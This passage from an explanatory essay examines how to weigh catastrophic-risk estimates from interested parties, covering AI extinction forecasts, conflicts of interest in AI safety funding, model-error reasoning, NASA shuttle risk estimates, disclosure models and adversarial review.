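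The apparent precision matters because researchers multiply these probabilities by enormous stakes. Cremer and Kemp cite the researcher Jason Matheney's low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. If all those lives count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is equivalent to saving 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. If the cut is one in 10 million, the figure is 1 billion, and there may be no way to tell which probability is right.

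### What happened when specialists and forecasters argued

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether discussion could bring such estimates closer together. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes the tournament, which included 80 specialists on AI, nuclear war, biology and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars.

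Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of specialists or superforecasters, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive explanations and for accuracy on questions that would be resolved soon. For distant events, they rewarded participants who correctly predicted others' answers.

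| Event by 2100 | Specialists (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The third row gives the AI specialists' estimate, which was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument and prizes for persuasion hardly narrowed the gap. But the two groups gave nearly the same estimate, about 0.004%, for natural dangers such as asteroids, so the specialists were not simply overrating every existential risk. They differed from the superforecasters on risks for which evidence was scarce, including AI, which also received most of the funding.

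The difference between the specialists and the superforecasters may come partly from how the specialists were selected and partly from what they know. About four in ten specialists had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a far higher share than among the superforecasters. A longer debate in 2023 did not settle whether selection or knowledge mattered more. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics discussed the subject for eight weeks. The median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 moved from 25% to 20% in the worried group and from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

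By 2025 the institute could check the tournament's short-term forecasts. Specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The specialists did better on AI, although both groups greatly underestimated the pace of progress. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022 the specialists had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters had put it at 2.3%.

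This result is evidence against one version of the charge of exaggeration, since specialists who hyped AI to attract grants would probably have predicted too much progress, not too little. It doesn't show that the specialists were right about extinction, because the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their worry about extinction. Someone can predict that a machine will soon solve hard mathematics problems without knowing whether it will ever try to harm anyone.

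### Whether governments should use these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from known physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so estimates rest only on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason why a government should let one person's judgement justify restrictions on everyone else.

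Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten events a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none happens, a common scoring rule, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, penalises the first forecaster by 0.0001 per event and the second by almost nothing. Both score extremely well, although the first may be overstating the danger a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be useful whether the risk is large or negligible, such as better security against cyberattacks.

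One reply is that a government can't avoid having an estimate. If it leaves a technology unregulated, it acts as though the danger were small. Stating a number at least lets others challenge that assumption. The blogger Scott Alexander defended personal probabilities in similar terms earlier in 2024. "Unlikely" can mean 1% to one official and 20% to another, and they may not notice that they disagree.

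How much the uncertainty matters also depends on the decision. With 8 billion people alive, a measure that removed one hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI would save an expected 2.4 million lives at the specialists' 3% and about 300,000 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A cheap measure is worth adopting at either figure, whereas a worldwide halt to AI development might be justified only at the higher one. But if the true risk were one in a billion, the same measure would save less than a tenth of a life. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, because neither group can rule out a risk that small.

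### Money from the companies under assessment

The field's donors have also helped fund the companies whose risks it studies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, hoping to make the company safer. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz has reportedly since moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle to avoid profiting from it personally. This removes much of his personal financial motive, but the money held for charity still grows when Anthropic's value rises.

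Personal ties are also close. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, led the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer put those pledges at about $37.8 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation and a *Forbes* estimate of the founders' shares. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kind of non-profit that might review the company.

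Organisations that might receive this money have different rules about accepting it. METR told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees. Even an organisation with a strict rule on direct gifts may unknowingly accept such money through a fund with many donors, unless the fund identifies whose money it is.

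Philanthropy has made work like the investigation of the Hugging Face attack possible. Redwood Research, one of the two groups involved, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that such organisations clearly would not exist without philanthropy and that governments had struggled to keep expert staff. He also rejected the idea that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation", although Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. So far, most of Coefficient's money has come from Facebook shares.

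TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites a forecast that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would help create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually, though only part of it would go to AI safety. TNW warns that if the companies' shares fell, money for scrutinising them would shrink just when the case for scrutiny grew stronger. It is doubtful that the case would grow stronger, since a crash might also mean that AI was less powerful than investors had thought. But a scandal exposed by a safety researcher could also bring the shares down, and the researcher's funding would fall with them.

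## How analysts use an estimate from an interested party

Almost everyone who estimates a catastrophic risk is an interested party, someone who stands to gain or lose from the result. Readers who accepted estimates only from disinterested people would have few to work with. A more useful question is how much an interested party's estimate should change a reader's mind. Philosophers, engineers and economists have developed several ways to answer it.

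### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose a company reports that its project has a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives the chance of catastrophe only if its argument is sound. It can't fully allow for model error, the possibility that the argument or model behind the figure is itself wrong. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

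P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A reader can estimate the chance of catastrophe by adding two terms. The first is the company's figure multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. A reader who finds the argument very solid might put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000. Catastrophe may be unlikely even with a flaw, so the reader might put that chance at 1 in 1,000 too, which makes the second term 1 in a million. If the company's figure is 1 in a billion, the first term adds almost nothing, and the total is about a thousand times the company's figure.

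A conflict of interest affects the second term. If it raises the chance of a serious flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the total becomes 1 in 100,000. It may also make the flaws more dangerous, because motivated reasoning leaves more mistakes that understate a danger than mistakes that exaggerate it. If this also raised the chance of catastrophe given a flaw to 1 in 100, the total would be 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues call this tendency expectation bias, and they expect protesters to have it in the opposite direction.

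If a risk estimate is around 10%, doubt about the argument behind it can lower the figure as easily as raise it. A 1% chance of a flaw could move it to anywhere between 9.9% and 10.9%. But an estimate of 1 in a billion can hardly fall, and the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed will almost always be higher. The formula therefore matters most for tiny probabilities. It adds little to estimates like Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, where everyone already agrees that the argument could be badly wrong.

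Another objection is that the formula would count against even dropping a pencil, since nobody can be certain that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism links dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Someone who is 90% sure that their method is mistaken, and that the company's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, should still put the risk at about 1 in 10 million (0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6).

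### Where the inputs could come from

The 1-in-1,000 figures are illustrations, but there is some evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000. One statistical model suggests that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even that range is a lower limit on the rate of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong perhaps 1 to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, but these were mostly rounding or copying mistakes, which often don't change the conclusion.

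A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. One collider safety paper used around 30 steps to estimate a risk of less than 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

Physicists can also make serious mistakes when they have every reason to be careful. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about three times what its designers had predicted, because they had assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb would contribute nothing. Fallout killed a member of a Japanese fishing crew. Johnson writes in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* that a later test, Castle Romeo, was also three times as powerful as predicted because of the same assumption. The designers gained nothing from either error,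 so an analyst shouldn't set the chance of a flaw near zero just because an assessor has no conflict of interest.

Evidence on how much a conflict adds is harder to find. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) come closest in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. One of the three worked at NASA, which funded the research. They compared rockets' actual risks with the risks that analysts could have calculated beforehand, and suggested how much to add to a calculation for dangers left out of it.

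| How people develop and run the system | Extra risk to add, as a multiple of the calculated risk | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Little time pressure, familiar technology, safety ahead of cost and schedule | About 1 | Delta rocket |
| Significant time pressure, new technology, safety ahead of cost and schedule | About 2 | The space shuttle, had managers put safety first |
| Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | About 4 | The space shuttle as it was |
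| Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond experience, cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

The middle two rows come closest to isolating the effect of an interest. With similar technology and time pressure, the extra risk doubles when managers care as much about money or deadlines as about safety. But the second row describes a shuttle programme that never existed, so its figure rests on judgement.

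These multiples also come from rockets that failed fairly often. Multiplying a claim of 1 in a billion by ten gives 1 in 100 million, far below the formula's 1 in a million. A multiple works if the dangers that analysts missed are roughly in proportion to the ones they found. But when their estimate is tiny, they may have missed the main danger.

The least certain input is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which analysts can sometimes take from a rival's estimate. Ron Fouchier put the risk that his influenza laboratory would start a pandemic below 1 in 33 billion a year, whereas the lowest figure from his critics Lipsitch and Inglesby was 1 in 10,000. A reader who is 99% confident in Fouchier's argument, and uses the critics' lowest figure for the case where it fails, would put the risk at about 1 in a million a year, some 33,000 times Fouchier's figure.

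Without a rival estimate, an analyst can start from an acceptable level of risk and calculate how unlikely a catastrophe would have to be if the safety argument were flawed. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept an expected loss of up to 1,000 lives from CERN's collider, out of the 6.5 billion people then alive. The formula's second term, which is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, then has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of similar quality were seriously flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues said that anyone relying on a lower number should have to argue for it, though they did not claim that the true chance was higher.

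A second argument can reduce the chance that a flaw in the first undermines the conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But two arguments from the same team probably share assumptions, so one wrong assumption could undermine both, just as one flood could disable both of a reactor's generators.

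### Checking the figure against a record

The space shuttle is an unusually good test of such estimates because NASA's managers and engineers gave very different odds of losing a shuttle, and the shuttles then flew often enough to compare those odds with the record. The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' odds, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

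NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing two particular flights and none of the other 133 was 0.01² × 0.99^133. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was 0.00001² × 0.99999^133. The first figure is about 260,000 times the second. A reader who began 99.9% sure that the managers were right should therefore end up favouring the engineers by about 260 to 1.

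The managers' figure may have been less extreme than Feynman reported. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA official recalls it as 1 in 10,000. The shuttle's flight record would still favour the engineers' estimate by about 2,700 to 1. Feynman also collected his estimates after the explosion, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic.

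Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but this record favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. The record of other rockets was much more informative. Louis Ullian, who was responsible for public safety during launches, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that mature designs might achieve a failure rate of 1 in 50, and that with great care NASA might do better than 1 in 100, but probably not reach 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets. NASA answered that the older rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

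Feynman also compared four estimates of how likely the main engines were to fail on a flight.

| Who estimated | Chance of engine failure per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Estimates of the risk were higher from people further removed from those who had to sell the engines or the programme, as a sceptic about self-assessment would predict. But the flight record doesn't show which estimate was best. The main engines caused neither shuttle disaster, and even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was about a 26% chance of 135 flights without an engine disaster.

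Near misses can add to a short record if an institution counts them as warnings. Hot gas had partly eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. In a test, a seal had failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. If a car drives over a bridge and a beam cracks a third of the way through, nobody should conclude that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

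NASA treated cracks in the engines' turbine blades in a similar way. At first, it certified a part for only half the time that two samples had run without trouble. It later set the limit for one set of blades at 1,375 seconds, although inspectors had already found a crack at that running time. Some officials then proposed counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely. An analyst who can't test an institution's overall figure can still check whether the institution has changed its definition of failure since making the estimate.

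NASA later used what it had learned from the accidents to calculate how dangerous the early flights had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly changed during the first 25 flights and fell sharply only after accidents had exposed its causes. Orr (2015) and Benjamin and colleagues both report her estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. A press report of an internal NASA study, reposted by collectSPACE, gives slightly different odds: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. At those odds, the chance of completing 24 flights before the first loss was only about 7%. NASA may have been very lucky, or the hindsight estimates may be somewhat too high.

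If the risk was near 1 in 10, the engineers were about ten times too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the real risk before the *Challenger* flight was about five times what a detailed analysis could have shown at the time, which was about 1 in 50. Honest ignorance therefore accounts for a factor of about five. The managers' figure was about 10,000 times too low, which leaves a factor of about 2,000 that ignorance does not explain.

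Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to convince the government of NASA's perfection so that it would keep funding the agency, or may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. NASA also distrusted statistics. Its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that "Statistics don't count for anything."

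### What the speaker would have said anyway

Many catastrophic risks have no record of similar events to check an estimate against, so the analyst has to judge how much to trust the assessor. An assessor's reassurance is strong evidence of safety only if the assessor would probably have said something different had the danger been real.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, so a reader starts by giving any one project a 10% chance of being dangerous. A company that profits from the projects warns the public about 10% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. An independent reviewer warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Both reassure the public about the rest.

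| What the reader hears | Dangerous projects | Safe projects | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance from the company | 90 | 891 | 9.2% |
| Reassurance from the reviewer | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| A warning from the company | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| A warning from the reviewer | 80 | 90 | 47% |

The company's reassurance is almost no evidence of safety, because the company would probably have given it even if there were danger. But the company rarely warns without cause, so its warning is slightly stronger evidence than the reviewer's, even though the reviewer is much better at spotting danger.

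That result depends on what the company gains from a warning. Some critics suspect that alarming claims help AI developers by making their products sound impressive. A company that benefits in this way might warn about 5% of safe projects instead of 1%, and a warning would then raise the chance of danger only to 18%. An analyst should therefore check that an admission really goes against the speaker's interest before giving it extra credit.

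The percentages are invented, and a real institution rarely makes enough predictions for anyone to measure them. Sometimes an insider gives a clue to what they might be. Johnson quotes the physicist John Ellis, who worked on one of CERN's safety reports and in 2010 called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". Ellis meant that natural collisions in space had already settled the question, and he may have been right. But if a review would have been reassuring whatever the truth, its conclusion is no evidence of safety, and a reader would have to rely on the physics in the report.

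### What silence and vague words reveal

The example assumed that the company always says something. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied what happens when a seller can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose a plant's yearly chance of an accident is 1, 2, 3 or 4 in 1,000, and the public considers these equally likely. The plant's owner knows the true figure and can either publish proof of it or stay silent.

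If every owner stayed silent, the public would assume the average risk, 2.5 in 1,000. Owners of plants with a risk of 1 or 2 would then publish, because their plants are safer than the public assumes. Silence would now suggest a risk of 3 or 4, so owners at 3 would publish too. The public could then infer that any plant whose owner stays silent has a risk of 4. Economists call this process unravelling. It reveals each plant's risk without a law requiring disclosure, as long as the public knows that owners have the evidence.

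Often the public doesn't know whether an owner has studied the danger. Suppose half the owners never have. Silence might then mean ignorance. The average risk among silent owners is about 2.8, so an owner who knows her risk is 3 is better off staying silent, and a silent owner who knows hers is 4 looks much safer than she is. Exxon had this advantage for decades, because few outsiders knew what its internal forecasts contained.

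Institutions can also gain by not investigating a risk, since they then have no findings to withhold. Requiring them to announce a safety study before it begins would help with withheld results, because outsiders could ask what became of the study, but it would not address studies they never start.

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled statements that nobody can verify and that cost nothing to make. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a regulator makes its rules as strict as it believes the danger requires. The company knows the danger but always wants the rules to be 10 points looser than that. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would report 50 when the truth was 60. The regulator would learn to add 10, the company would subtract more, and the regulator could no longer infer the danger from an exact figure.

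A company that wants looser rules than the danger requires can still inform a regulator truthfully if its message is vague. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, the company wants rules 10 points looser than the danger requires, and it reports only "low" (up to 70) or "high" (above 70). The regulator sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, 35 or 85. If the danger is exactly 70, the company wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both. At 50 it wants 40, so it says "low". At 90 it wants 80, so it says "high", because 35 would be too loose even for the company. It has no reason to lie in either case. But if it wanted rules 25 or more points looser than the danger required, no message could be informative.

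The model helps explain why interested parties so often say that a risk is "low" or "negligible" instead of giving a number. "Low" covers 70% of the model's scale and "high" only 30%, so "high" gives the regulator much more information. The model leaves out the damage that real companies can do to their reputations by misleading a regulator. A regulator can use companies' concern for their reputations by asking for predictions that can soon be checked. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a theory of rare disasters against the smaller, more frequent accidents that it also predicts.

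### Johnson's test for courts

Judges who hear a case about a dangerous experiment can't redo the risk calculation, and Johnson thinks they shouldn't try. He considers very low probabilities of disaster essentially meaningless, because the chance of an error in the assessment is so much larger. He thinks judges should instead examine the assessors and how they worked.

A judge would ask how new and unsettled the underlying theory is, and how many untested assumptions the calculation needs. She would ask whether the institution's culture encourages people to ignore bad news. Before the *Challenger* launch, for example, a contractor's engineers argued that the booster seals would not work in the cold, but managers went ahead. She would also ask whether the assessors depend on the institution for their careers, and whether anyone might have faked results. A judge doesn't need a physics degree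 to consider these questions, and courts already examine bias when they decide how far to believe a witness.

Johnson also suggests comparing what experts say about their own field with what they say about others. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes at CERN's collider "essentially nonexistent". But writing about the 2008 financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that unlikely events deserve attention when they could do great harm. She recognised the tension and admitted that she did not quite know how to resolve it. A judge could use the comparison to ask her why the two cases differ, but it does not prove a double standard, since physicists may understand collisions better than bankers understood mortgages.

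Johnson wants a test under which either side could win, but he does not say how much each factor should count. Almost any experiment at the edge of knowledge involves new theory, difficult calculations and experts who want it to go ahead. Depending on how strict they are, judges could stop nearly all such experiments or excuse the same faults as normal for the field.

In the model-error formula, Johnson's test addresses the chance that the argument is flawed, but it is much less informative about the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Johnson accepts that an experiment can be perfectly safe even when its assessment is wrong, so a court would need other evidence about the danger before stopping the experiment.

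He also distrusts small numbers more than Ord and colleagues do. They think people can calculate some tiny probabilities well, and note that nobody could run a lottery otherwise. Lottery odds are reliable because the organisers know exactly how the lottery works, and a judge could ask how closely the process behind a claimed risk resembles a lottery.

### Making opponents work together

In court, each side defends its own estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend a procedure proposed by the physicist Francesco Calogero, in which a blue team tries to assess the risk objectively and a red team tries to show that the danger is real. The teams criticise each other's work and revise their own over several rounds. The red team also has an interest, but it is a useful one because the team succeeds by finding mistakes that the blue team would prefer not to see.

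Similarly, NASA had a separate group test the shuttle's software. The group tested each new program as a demanding customer would and treated any error as serious. Feynman thought this system was excellent, but he had found standards slipping for the boosters and engines. The testers worked in the same organisation as everyone else, which suggests that insiders can be good critics when their job is to find faults. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests to save money.

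In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean, often with a neutral referee. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it himself. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest people, about a fifth of the total.

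Fouchier and his critics could have used this method to test his two reductions of a hundredfold each, one for medical treatment and one for quarantine. They could have agreed in advance on how to measure the infectiousness of treated patients and how often laboratory workers fail to notice an exposure. Neither measurement would have required releasing a dangerous virus.

The method works less well when the opponents can't find a test that would settle the matter soon. The 2023 debate about AI, for example, did little to narrow the disagreement between the worried participants and the sceptics. The opponents may also share a blind spot, particularly if they trained in the same field. An institution that profits from uncertainty may refuse to take part, though a public refusal would be informative.

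### When judging the source is a fallacy

Logicians warn against dismissing an argument because of who makes it. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who paid for it, so a defender of self-assessment can fairly ask critics to find the mistake instead of discussing motives.

The objection holds whenever a reader can check the whole argument. Adrian Kent had good reason to be suspicious of the collider reviews, but his criticism was convincing because he showed that specific numbers were wrong. If he had checked every step and found no error, he would have had no reason to discount the result further because of the reviewers' careers, since his check would already have accounted for that concern.

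Few readers can check everything in a risk assessment. The rest have to trust the assessors to have reported every accident, chosen fair failure rates and mentioned the studies that went badly. The assessors' interests are therefore relevant to whether readers should believe them on those points, as a witness's interests are in court.

Even then, a conflict of interest is a reason to give a claim less weight, not to believe the opposite. In the example with 1,000 projects, the company's reassurance still lowered the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 9.2%. Anyone who concluded that the project must be dangerous because the company called it safe would be committing the fallacy. The same applies to claims by critics who campaign against a technology or depend on public concern for their funding.

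Most assessments contain both claims that readers can check and claims that rest on the assessor's judgement. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that Fouchier multiplied his numbers correctly, and his patent is irrelevant to that. But the two reductions, each by a factor of 100, were his own judgement, so it was reasonable for readers to consider what he stood to lose.
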